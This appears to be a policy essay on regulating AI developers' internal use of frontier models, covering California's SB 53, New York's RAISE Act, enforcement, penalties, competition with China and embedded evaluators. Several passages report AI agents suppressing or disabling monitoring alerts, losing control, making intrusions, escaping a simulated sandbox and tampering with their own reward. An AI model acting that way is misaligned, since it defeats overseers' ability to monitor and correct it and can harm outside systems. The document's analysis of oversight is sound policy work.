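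New York lets its AI office share the summaries and requires it to consider sending them to the state attorney general. A summary remains exempt from New York's freedom of information law after the office shares it. But state law cannot bind a federal agency, so whether an agency could keep its copy confidential would depend on the trade secret exemption in the federal Freedom of Information Act. The New York State Senate's *Section 1429* (2026) also allows the office to consider further publication requirements. That gives developers some warning, which under *Monsanto* should make it harder for them to claim later that they expected permanent secrecy.

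EU officials may have less confidential information to protect about models that companies use only internally. Kwon and Casper explain that companies must give the Commission a detailed model report when they place a model on the market. For a purely internal model, the Commission mainly gets a "high-level description" of the company's safety processes.

### A useful report without the methods

Delaney and colleagues, at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), want each report to make a "safety case", a structured argument that using the model internally is acceptably safe. They consider two dangers, that the model misbehaves on its own and that an employee misuses or steals it. They say the developer should assess whether the model or employee has the means, motive and opportunity to do serious harm.

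| | Evidence about the model | Evidence about employees |
|---|---|---|
| Means | Scores on coding and AI research tests; share of the company's real engineering tasks it can complete | How much more the model helps with weapons or cyberattacks than public models do |
| Motive | Behaviour in staged tests where it seems to be unwatched; cases of cheating on tasks | Background checks; breaches of security rules |
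| Opportunity | What it can access; how much of its code goes into use without human review; how often monitors catch known bad behaviour | Number of people at each level of access; number who can use versions with reduced safeguards |

Very little of this describes how the company trained the model. A developer could report, for example, that its monitor caught 90% of planted sabotage attempts without explaining how the monitor works or which attempts it missed. Delaney and colleagues would put the evidence about employees in a confidential annex, because a malicious insider could use it as a guide. The evidence about the model is better suited to a public summary, redacted where necessary.

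Some of their other suggestions would reveal more, such as having developers report how much less computing power they need each year to reach the same performance, and how they divide computing power between experiments designed by people and those designed by models. Rivals would find both figures valuable. The full technical annex would also contain prompts and scoring criteria. These details belong in the regulator's copy.

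Even a careful public summary may reveal some things a developer wants to keep secret. Delaney and colleagues recommend comparing internal models with public ones, which would be hard to do without revealing that the developer has a better model than it has released. Charnock and colleagues count this comparison among the four disclosures with the most benefit for the least risk. For more sensitive facts about how models are related, they suggest telling regulators first and the public after a short delay. This approach could also work for disclosing that a new model exists.

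The IAPS standard also calls for developers to give the strongest arguments against their own conclusions and explain any missing evidence. When METR assessed GPT-5, for instance, it explained that it had skipped certain sabotage tests because the model's limited abilities made them unnecessary. Without such explanations, a reader cannot tell whether a company withheld a result or never ran the test.

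### What secrecy costs the public

Confidentiality can make reports more honest. Charnock and colleagues warn that if companies had to publish everything they learned about their internal practices, they might avoid examining them closely. They describe how David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. A company would be much less willing to allow this if the attacker had to publish each flaw before anyone could fix it.

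But if confidentiality is strong enough to satisfy developers, everyone else has to rely on officials, who receive summaries and not the underlying data. The Knight Institute argues in the xAI case that technology companies act as gatekeepers of information about their AI systems. Its argument applies even more strongly to internal models, because outsiders cannot experiment with them as they can with a public chatbot. OES will publish yearly figures on safety incidents from 2027, but the law does not require it to publish anything about the internal-use summaries. New York's yearly report, due from 2028, can include any information that its AI office considers relevant to model safety.

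Independent reviewers can help, but the public then has to trust the reviewers, as it does with METR's heavily redacted October assessment of Anthropic.

A time limit on secrecy would be a reasonable compromise, because many commercial secrets in AI lose value as newer models overtake older ones. SB 53 makes developers keep the unredacted text for five years but does not make them publish it afterwards. Legislators could let developers redact trade secrets for, say, two years, and then require them to publish each passage unless they could show it was still valuable. Security details would have to stay secret while the company used the same defences. Judging by *Monsanto*, legislators would do better to announce such a rule before developers file the reports it covers.

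## Whether rules on internal use can be enforced

A reporting rule works only if developers report honestly, and opponents of regulating internal use doubt that a government could tell when a developer doesn't. A developer could use a model internally for months without the required assessment, or understate its capabilities in a report, and outsiders wouldn't notice because there would be no customers to complain.

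The objection is also that rules that are hard to enforce would be unfair to honest companies. An honest company would run the tests and report bad results, while a dishonest rival could skip them and get ahead. Officials would then see problems only at the honest company. Experience elsewhere supports this worry. LawAI (2026) observes that companies commonly answer compulsory requests for information with inaccurate or outdated data, and that many agencies can't afford to pursue them. Thomas Woodside, co-founder of the Secure AI Project, told Transformer that with California's confidential reports "there's no way to know from the outside" what companies write.

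### Knowing enough to ask

Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem that makes enforcement even harder. A regulator normally establishes its authority over an activity before it demands information, checks compliance and punishes breaches. With internal use, establishing that authority depends on facts such as how much computing went into a model, what it can do and what staff use it for. Only the developer has those facts, and the regulator cannot demand them until it has shown that the law applies. Under the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, for example, the Department of Energy would have to know that a developer was covered before it could demand anything. Kwon and Casper think a company could break that law for years unless an employee spoke up or the company released the model.

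The problem is less severe for well-known companies. Officials don't need a special power to learn that OpenAI and Anthropic train frontier models, and are more likely to miss a secretive company that sells nothing. But they don't know which models the well-known companies have, so they may not know what to ask for.

General investigative powers can partly address this problem. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September 2026 in a wider inquiry into its cybersecurity incidents, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). In November he sued the company for unfair competition and public nuisance, neither of which is specific to AI. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI admitted losing control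 of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That is more than the company had publicly disclosed or outside researchers had found.

An investigation can uncover facts that voluntary disclosure did not. But Bonta opened his only after Hugging Face had detected the attack and OpenAI had acknowledged it. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports that the complaint also accuses OpenAI of answering his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office, and no court has ruled on the allegations.

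### What each kind of evidence can show

Registration, which New York's law requires and California's does not, deals with the first part of the circularity because officials can use a register to find out whom to question. But Kwon and Casper point out that the register doesn't list a developer's internal models or their capabilities.

Incident reports reveal more, but only after something has gone wrong. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) lists what California counts as a critical safety incident: unauthorised access to model weights, a loss of control that causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model deceiving its developer to subvert safety controls. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, quoted by Transformer, doubts that even the Hugging Face attack would have qualified. California's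 15-day reporting deadline runs from the day the developer discovers the incident, so a company that never reviews its logs may have nothing to report. Anthropic found the three intrusions by its models only by reviewing its records.

Employees can reveal what a company leaves out of its filings. SB 53 forbids retaliation against staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, and lets them sue. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates on any investigation. An engineer outside the safety team who notices a problem has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Kwon and Casper find no equivalent protections in the RAISE Act. They add that, to report a problem, an employee must recognise it, understand its legal significance and accept a risk to their career.

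In October, OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. That fear hurts a regulator that depends on tips, whether or not it is justified.

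Computing records are harder to fake when a developer rents machines from a cloud provider, as many do, because the provider meters their use for billing. A developer with its own data centres would hold all the records itself. An auditor could take the total computing used, subtract what went to customers and to training, and treat a large remainder as a sign of heavy internal use. But the remainder would not show what the model was doing. The subtraction is also unreliable because reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success, uses computing in much the same way as ordinary work, so the two are hard to tell apart.

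Outside auditors can examine the logs and test results behind a summary. But Transformer notes that the Illinois audits will check whether a company follows its own safety plan, not whether the plan is any good. Reviews that developers arrange voluntarily have a different weakness. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) assessed part of an Anthropic risk report that relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including internal tests and a staff survey. METR had seen some of that evidence through other work with Anthropic but did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave the evidence out.

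### Evaluators inside the company

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei pledged to place independent evaluators inside Anthropic, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Such evaluators could watch ordinary internal use before anything went wrong, which is not possible with registers and incident reports.

Anthropic's outside evaluators have started work. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported on 15 October that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, will send six people for four months. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the four claims that Apollo will test, including that OpenAI's models "have not attempted subversion during internal use". Apollo did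 not say when it would begin, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams can see, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Agreed claims, models and periods |
| Conversations with staff | Staff can share information much as they would with a colleague | Staff whom OpenAI has approved; Apollo can ask for others |
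| Publication | Anthropic has no veto but can require redactions in categories set in advance | Apollo reaches its own conclusions; OpenAI can limit the evidence it publishes |
| Dispute over secrecy | METR can say publicly that a redaction was unjustified | Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions |

Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

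The other three organisations have narrower jobs at OpenAI. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

This is less than the "employee-like access" Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replies that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors and that the industry has no standards for such work yet. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements as valuable and voluntary, but concludes that they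 don't meet the September pledge.

Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compares its arrangement with six independent evaluators to the supervision of large banks, where government examiners work on the premises, and concedes that the parallel is imperfect. One difference is the size of the team. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that six people cannot audit a frontier lab and will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents.

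A bigger difference is that a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners, while Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators and negotiate the terms. As late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish, according to people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Anthropic says this doesn't accurately describe all of its discussions. Anthropic is also paying another evaluator, Accenture, which is already its partner in a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* cites an open letter in which evaluators argue against combining the two roles.

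METR and Apollo are assessing risk, and nobody has appointed them to check compliance with SB 53. If they found a breach, they might be able to publish it, but they could not order the company to stop. To use embedded evaluators for enforcement, legislators would have to give them a right of entry and a duty to report to the state, within the constitutional limits on inspection.

### Who reads the reports in California

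In July 2026, Transformer found that a single AI science adviser at OES was responsible for reviewing developers' internal-use risk assessments. It is unclear whether the office has added reviewers since. Michael Chen, who worked with Ziosi on the Carnegie Endowment's report about SB 53, had joined OES by November, but he may be that adviser. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that Governor Gavin Newsom has signed an executive order to accelerate AI oversight. Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) reports that the attorney general's office, which enforces SB 53, announced plans in 2025 to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists".

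If SB 53 covered six companies, they would send OES 24 summaries a year. One expert could read them all, but checking them would take far more people, since METR has six people inside Anthropic alone. Carnegie's report describes the law as "trust but verify", with government bodies able to test companies' claims, but Kwon and Casper find no independent verification mechanism in the statute. Carnegie's phrase describes the attorney general's role better than OES's, because he can investigate and sue over false statements, while OES mostly has to accept the summaries as submitted.

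### What a breach would cost

SB 53 caps the civil penalty at $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer at the law's $500 million revenue threshold, and 0.005% for a developer with an assumed annual revenue of $20 billion.

For a company that cares only about money, compliance pays when

p × F > G

where p is the probability that the state detects and proves the breach, F is the penalty, and G is what the company gains from the breach. Suppose the $20 billion developer has promised in its published framework to finish certain tests before staff use a new model widely. SB 53 penalises a developer that fails to follow its own framework. The company skips the tests and gains two weeks, which are worth $50 million. The revenue, the two weeks and the $50 million are all assumptions.

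If the state counts one violation, breaking the promise pays even when detection is certain, because the company gains $50 million and loses $1 million. The penalty would have to be much larger:

| Chance of detection and proof | Penalty above which compliance pays | Share of annual revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $50 million | 0.25% |
| 50% | $100 million | 0.5% |
| 10% | $500 million | 2.5% |
| 1% | $5 billion | 25% |

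Kwon and Casper suggest fines that scale with revenue. The EU AI Act lets the Commission fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover, which would be $600 million in this case. With a fine that large, complying would cost less than the expected fine once the chance of detection passed one in twelve.

California's maximum may still be enough to make companies file simple paperwork. With a 10% chance of detection, a $1 million penalty deters breaches worth less than $100,000, and a company that has already assessed its model probably gains less than that by not sending the summary. The same penalty is much too small to deter a company from hiding an alarming result. An approval rule would need even larger penalties. If a law made the same company wait 90 days before using its model, and each day was worth as much as in the example, the company would gain about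 $320 million by ignoring the law. At a 10% chance of detection, the penalty would have to exceed $3.2 billion.

In its suit against OpenAI, California is also asking the court to take away any profits from the alleged misconduct, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). This is a weaker deterrent than it seems, because a company that isn't caught keeps all of those profits. If the developer in the example had to give up its $50 million and pay another $1 million, complying would be more profitable only if the chance of detection was above 98%. The state also wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, a defendant would owe $200,000.

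The calculation leaves out the other costs of being caught. A developer that sells to banks and governments could lose $500 million of business after a scandal. At a 10% chance of detection, that loss would be enough to deter the breach without any fine. But this deterrent is weakest where internal use is most secret, because a company that keeps its models to itself has no customers to lose.

### Accounting and laboratories

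Supporters of regulation can reply that governments already police much conduct they can't see. Companies keep their accounts in private, but since 2002 American law has made the chief executive and chief financial officer of a public company certify its financial reports, and they can go to prison for knowingly certifying a false one. Laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens keep inventories and access records for inspectors to check. Kwon and Casper add that drug companies submit trial plans and results to the Food and Drug Administration before and during testing.

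These systems require a record, punish people who falsify it and, in accounting, make a named person responsible for it, so they don't depend on an official being present when someone breaks the rules. Kwon and Casper suggest something similar for AI, where executives would be personally liable for knowingly misrepresenting what their internal systems can do. That would strengthen deterrence, since an executive might receive only a small part of a $50 million gain but would serve the whole of a prison sentence.

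The reply also weakens the complaint about honest firms. Some companies commit accounting fraud for years before anyone finds out, while their honest competitors pay for audits, yet few people conclude that companies should stop keeping accounts. The burden on honest developers is also fairly small if they only have to write a summary every three months.

The comparison with accounting fails in three ways. First, most financial transactions involve someone else who keeps a record, so an auditor can ask a bank to confirm a balance, but an internal agent's work may leave no record outside the company except a cloud provider's bill. Second, accountants share detailed rules about what counts as a misstatement, while AI developers have no agreed standard for an adequate risk assessment. Third, an executive could truthfully certify a summary that was too vague to be useful.

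The last difference is that an AI agent may interfere with the records of its own behaviour. OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to an Associated Press account of California's complaint. An executive who relied on those monitors could sign a false report in good faith, and a penalty for knowing misrepresentation would not apply. A record-keeping rule for internal use would therefore have to make developers store the logs where their agents cannot change them.

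## Competitive disadvantage and relocation

A developer could obey every rule on internal use and still lose out if its competitors faced none. Opponents of regulation often say so as if it were a single point, but it contains four claims, and evidence for one does little for the others:

- Compliance slows a developer down. The evidence would be hours, money and days of delay.
- Regulated developers lose to unregulated ones in the same country. Testing this means comparing companies on either side of a legal threshold.
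- The country falls behind China. This depends on the size of its lead and how much of that lead a rule would use up.
- Developers move the regulated work abroad. The evidence would be staff, machines or models that moved because of the rule rather than for cheaper power or lower taxes.

### What a report costs and what a wait costs

The US Commerce Department estimated in a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024) that regular reporting would take 5,000 hours a year across the whole industry. It thought that between zero and 15 companies were large enough to be covered. Developers of the largest models would have had to notify the department of their training plans every quarter, then answer questions about security and safety tests within 30 days. The rule never took effect, because President Trump revoked the order behind it in January 2025.

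Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, divides the department's total of about 5,000 hours among 15 companies and gets 333 hours each. Five companies would have 1,000 hours each. Trade associations told the department that its total was far too low, and Rinehart adds that agencies often base such figures on an analyst's personal judgement. He asked three chatbots to play a compliance officer and got first-year estimates from 280 to 1,140 hours. Chatbot guesses are weak evidence, but the top figure is useful as a deliberately high estimate.

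If lawyers did all the work at about $100 an hour, the wage that California's economists used for a different law, 333 hours would cost about $34,000 a year. Even 1,140 hours at an assumed $1,000 an hour would cost $1.1 million, or 0.2% of revenue for a company at California's $500 million threshold. The business groups' letter in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) called the frequency of SB 53's quarterly summaries unnecessary and warned about hackers, but did not estimate the cost of the work.

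The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated the cost of complying with the strictest draft of the EU's AI rules, which included internal and external evaluations, documentation and a quality management system. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, its figures add up to about €1.4 million, or 0.07% of the investment in the model. The group wanted stricter rules, and its investment figure includes the full price of chips that a company can reuse for later models, which makes the percentage lower. But the compliance cost is still only about 3.4% of the estimated staff bill for one year.

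The same estimate assumes that five extra employees would spend more than five months evaluating that model. The developer pays their salaries either way, but it loses those months only if the law makes other employees wait for the evaluation to finish before using the model. That delay would matter much more to the developer than the salaries.

No bill in Congress requires developers to wait 30 days for approval of internal use, so any estimate of what that would cost is hypothetical. If two weeks are worth $50 million to a large developer, as in the example about penalties, a 30-day wait would cost it about $107 million, roughly 90 times the highest estimate of reporting costs above and 3,000 times the official one. According to the America First Policy Institute, the best internal models were two months ahead of public ones in early 2026. Because the dollar value of a head start is a guess,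 it may be safer to measure delays against that two-month lead.

The comparison should include emergency orders. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could suspend internal use of a model provisionally for 45 days or, after a written finding, for 90 days, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026).

| Rule | Time lost | Share of a two-month lead |
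|---|---|---|
| Quarterly report | None | None |
| Evaluation alongside internal use | None | None |
| 30-day wait for approval | 30 days | Half |
| Provisional emergency order | Up to 45 days | Three quarters |
| The wait Amodei suggests before a model helps to build its successor | 60 to 90 days | All of it, or one and a half times as much |
| Final emergency order | Up to 90 days, or longer if renewed | One and a half times as much |

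A delay could also grow from one model to the next. If each model has to wait w days, and a fraction a of that wait also holds up its successor, the delay to the nth model is

w × (1 + (n − 1) × a)

With a compulsory 30-day wait for each model, the fourth generation arrives 30 days late if the earlier waits don't slow its development, and 120 days late if each wait delays the next model by the full 30 days. The delay passed on is probably closer to zero for now, because staff can keep working with the previous model while they wait. If the new model would make the whole research effort 20% faster, 30 days with the old one achieve what 25 days with the new one would have. Each wait then delays the next model by five days, and the fourth is 45 days late. As research becomes more automated and depends more on the newest model, the delay passed on gets closer to the full 30 days. Supporters of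 a compulsory wait also give automated research as their reason for wanting one.

### Rivals at home

A regulation puts a company at a competitive disadvantage only if its rivals don't have to follow it. In the United States, the most important rivals are mostly subject to the same rules. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* points out that most major AI companies operate in California and are unlikely to keep different safety practices in different states, so SB 53 works as a national standard. A 30-day wait that applied to all of them would delay each by the same amount, so their order would not change.

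The companies most likely to escape regulation are those below the thresholds. The business groups that wrote to the Assembly committee complained that SB 53 covers large companies but leaves out small ones that can build equally risky models, and gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. Brookings reports a related worry that developers might keep training runs just under 10^26 operations, or arrange their business to keep revenue below $500 million. This would be strange under a disclosure rule, since a company would give up sales or a better model to avoid paperwork costing at most a fraction of a percent of its revenue. It would make more sense if crossing a threshold meant waiting months for a licence.

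Another reason to exempt small developers, separate from risk, is that the rule would otherwise favour the biggest companies. Much of the cost of compliance is fixed, and the Future Society estimates that the total rises from 0.07% of investment for the largest models to 1.34% for models trained with a hundredth of the computation.

The largest developers complain more about the number of laws than about any one of them. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* reports that Meta, OpenAI, Google and Andreessen Horowitz have warned that any state legislation would overburden AI companies, and want Congress to override it. For internal use, the duplication is fairly small so far because New York and Illinois largely copied California, but it could grow. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), New York's regulators can write their own rules under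 the RAISE Act, while California's officials can only recommend new definitions to the legislature. New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents also starts when a developer has a "reasonable belief" that one has happened, so the developer may have to report while still investigating. These are good arguments for a single federal reporting duty, but not for having no duty.

### The lead over China

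CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* attributes the federal government's opposition to state frontier laws to concern that they could discourage AI development. For internal use, Chinese law gives this concern a basis. China's 2023 measures on generative AI impose duties on services offered to the public and expressly exclude companies that develop or use the technology without doing so. A Chinese developer can therefore use a new model internally without meeting those duties, while an American one has to report to California.

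The size of the lead is harder to establish. Epoch AI has estimated that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are about four months behind the best closed ones. Since many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, this is a rough guide to the gap between the United States and China. But the estimate covers only released models, and Chinese companies may also have better ones in-house.

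Quarterly reporting would not shorten a four-month lead. A single 30-day wait for approval would shorten it by a quarter, and if each wait also delayed every later model by 30 days, the lead would be gone by the fourth generation. The argument about China is therefore weak against disclosure requirements but serious against approval requirements, and it gets stronger as research becomes more automated.

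Theft complicates this, because a Chinese spy who stole an unreleased American model could close the gap in a day. That is why the America First Policy Institute wants the government to know about such models. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who supports the FRONTIER Act, argues more broadly in the Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* that "innovation and guardrails are not opposites" and that the country needs both to stay ahead of its adversaries. If theft would wipe out a four-month lead, a one-off 30-day wait would have to make theft at least roughly 25 percentage points less likely to make up for the delay. That is a lot to expect of a review that may not even look at security. A duty to report on security would cause no delay, so it would be worthwhile even if it prevented very little theft.

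### What would have to move

Relocation would be worse for the public than an ordinary loss of business, because the risky work would continue where the original government could no longer see it. Whether a developer could escape a law by moving depends on whether the law is tied to the company, the place where people use the model, or the place where the model reaches customers.

| Law | Training elsewhere | Internal use elsewhere |
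|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Makes no difference under its definitions | Makes no difference under its definitions, though California's authority would be weaker over a company with no presence there |
| RAISE Act | Duties remain if the company also operates or sells the model in New York | Probably escapes if nothing happens in New York |
| EU AI Act | Duties begin once the model is available in the EU | Probably escapes until then |
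| Commerce Department's 2024 proposal | Duties remain, even for a foreign branch | Makes no difference, since training and large computing clusters were the triggers |

SB 53 does not define the developers it covers by location. The US Constitution limits how far one state can regulate business in another, but in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in cruel conditions, although farmers in other states would bear nearly all the cost. That law applied to meat sold in California, so a developer that sold nothing in the state and had no staff there would have a much better case against SB 53.

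The RAISE Act is easier to avoid because, as Kwon and Casper find, its geographic scope is limited to New York. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable* explains that the EU's rules depend on when a provider first makes its model available there, so training it elsewhere makes no difference. For internal use, an American developer would hardly need to move anything, because it could keep its new models away from its European offices until release. That would deprive those offices of useful tools without making the EU any safer.

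The Commerce Department's proposal would have covered any company organised under American law, "including foreign branches", and anyone located in the United States. A developer would have needed a separate foreign company and staff outside the country to avoid it, and the link to its American parent might still have caused legal problems. A federal law written this way would be much harder to avoid by moving than a state law.

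Computing is the easiest part of a developer's operations to separate from the rest. Engineers in San Francisco can run a model on machines anywhere, and OpenAI was building a vast data centre in Texas before SB 53 passed. Moving the machines doesn't free a developer from a law that applies to the company wherever its machines are. A developer can copy its weights abroad in hours, but it may need an export licence, as the June order against Anthropic showed. Staff are the hardest to move, because researchers have families, visas and offers from nearby competitors.

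To show that SB 53 had driven work away, someone would have to compare where developers' researchers worked before and after January 2026, and allow for moves that had other causes. A new data centre in another state would be poor evidence, since companies were choosing sites for their land and electricity long before the law. A threat to leave would also be poor evidence, since a company can make one without planning to move.

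Stem-cell research is a better-documented case of scientists responding to a restriction. In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for work on human embryonic stem cells to cell lines that already existed. Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, compared American publications in the field with those from other countries and with related research. They estimate that American output fell 35 to 40 percent short of the expected level. Most of the shortfall came between 2001 and 2003, and it later shrank, largely because of elite American institutions and scientists who worked with foreign partners.

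The study counts papers, so it can't show how many scientists moved. It does show that a national restriction can shift research quickly, and that researchers can adapt without emigrating. Bush's policy took money away, so it is more like an approval rule that stops some projects altogether than a duty to report, which costs very little.

In 1978, Walter Gilbert's team from Harvard flew to a high-security laboratory at Porton Down, in England, to try to clone the human insulin gene, because American guidelines demanded stricter containment for human DNA than Harvard could provide. Stephen Hall recounts in *Invisible Frontiers* (1987) that the experiment failed. The Californian company Genentech succeeded first by building the gene from synthetic DNA, which avoided the strictest requirements. An AI developer might also find that changing its method works better than moving abroad, for example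 by splitting a large model into several that each stay under a regulatory threshold.

### Common rules as a way out of the race

Supporters of regulation argue that competition is a reason to regulate. If every developer would rather slow down but none will go first, a rule that binds them all lets them slow down without any of them falling behind the others.

Anthropic made this argument when it supported SB 53 in 2025. In a letter to the Assembly committee, it warned that without the bill, developers could face growing pressure to "dial back their own safety and disclosure programs in order to compete". This claim was more limited than the one Amodei made a year later. A disclosure rule can stop companies from competing by publishing less, but they can still compete on speed.

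In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed three steps to manage the speed of AI development: outside evaluators inside each company, coordination across the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed only to the first, the one step it could take on its own. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and matched that pledge, according to the news agency ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Their agreement is evidence that leading developers feel the pressure they describe. But they gave up little by agreeing, because neither promised to slow down if the other did.

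Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied a few days later that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that he pointed to Meta's own delay of a model. If companies already hold back when they see a danger, competition must constrain them somewhat less than Amodei suggests. Anthropic's delay of at least six months to its next training run supports Zuckerberg's point better than Amodei's. Still, companies can choose short delays they can tolerate and refuse longer ones. A developer that is far ahead or far behind also loses less by waiting than one that is level with its rivals.

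President Trump objects to regulation itself. MeriTalk reports that he has repeatedly rejected calls for more regulation and prefers voluntary commitments, such as the safety principles he called "morally binding". A voluntary commitment does not end the race, because each developer can still gain by breaking it. Trump's view will still matter after Democrats take control of Congress in January. Lau and colleagues put their majorities at 259 or more in the House and 56 in the Senate, both well short of the two thirds needed to override a veto.

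Even a federal law would have limits, because the collective-action problem Schiff describes affects the industry "globally". American rules would end the race between Anthropic and OpenAI, but both would still be racing Chinese developers. This may not matter much if the delay is short, but the argument for a long delay depends on Amodei's last step, cooperation between countries, which is also the hardest to achieve.

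### Agreements between competitors

AI developers that agree with each other to slow down, without a law requiring it, may break competition law. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids agreements that restrict competition, including those that limit "technical development". In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning exhaust fumes better than the law required. The carmakers had not fixed prices, so an agreement about technology can be illegal on its own.

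Huijts thinks coordination on frontier AI could raise the same problem, particularly if it restricts innovation or puts new competitors at a disadvantage. He distinguishes it from cooperation on safety, and expects that companies could discuss common safety standards if they did so carefully and left others free to enter the market and expand. A shared test for whether an agent can escape its sandbox would probably be acceptable. An agreement that nobody will train a larger model before next summer looks much more like limiting output, and would also protect whichever company was ahead when it began.

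Article 101 allows some restrictive agreements that promote technical progress and give consumers a fair share of the benefit, if the restrictions are indispensable and don't eliminate competition. AI developers could argue that a pause prevents disasters, but they would have to show that no milder agreement would achieve the same result.

American law is at least as awkward for AI developers who agree on a pause. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineers' association's ban on competitive bidding. The association had argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court refused to accept that competition itself was too dangerous. AI developers would be making a similar argument, although they could say that they still competed on everything except the pace of new models.

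Legislation avoids most of this difficulty. If Congress sets the same waiting period for every developer, the companies don't need to agree on one. They may also campaign together for such a law, because American antitrust law generally protects joint appeals to the government, even from competitors who would profit from the result.

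## Effects on developers' own safety research

A legal pause or waiting period meant to make AI models safer could also delay the work of each company's own safety researchers. They also use the newest models, often in more dangerous versions than their colleagues do, so a rule that treated all internal use alike would burden them first.

### Why safety research needs dangerous models

A model that has learned to refuse harmful requests is hard to test. If it won't explain how to grow a virus, the tester cannot tell whether it lacks the knowledge or is withholding it. Testers therefore prefer helpful-only versions, which are not trained to refuse. OpenAI gave some to the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government testing body, and switched off certain protections so that the institute could probe the others separately. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration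 with US CAISI and UK AISI* says that government testers "materially improved" the security of the company's systems.

Some safety experiments require a model that researchers have made worse on purpose, which an authority that approved only well-behaved models would have to refuse. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes one such experiment. Models earn rewards in training environments, which are practice tasks, and a model could succeed at some of Anthropic's by cheating. The company suspected that these faulty environments had partly caused its July incidents, so it trained a large model on 80 such environments. It then tested the model in simulations where another model invented the result of every action. The model broke out of its simulated sandbox, attacked other companies' simulated systems, tampered with its own reward and gave advice on bioweapons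 to satisfy a grader. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved as badly.

Tests of hacking ability are the most hazardous of the three. Anthropic explains that these tests favour persistence and creative ways around obstacles, and that testers run them many thousands of times. The Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's own three intrusions all began in such tests. A government tester, UK AISI, also reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet after AISI deliberately connected it for a test. Safety research may need some relief from rules on internal use, but it can also harm outsiders.

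### How rules could get in the way

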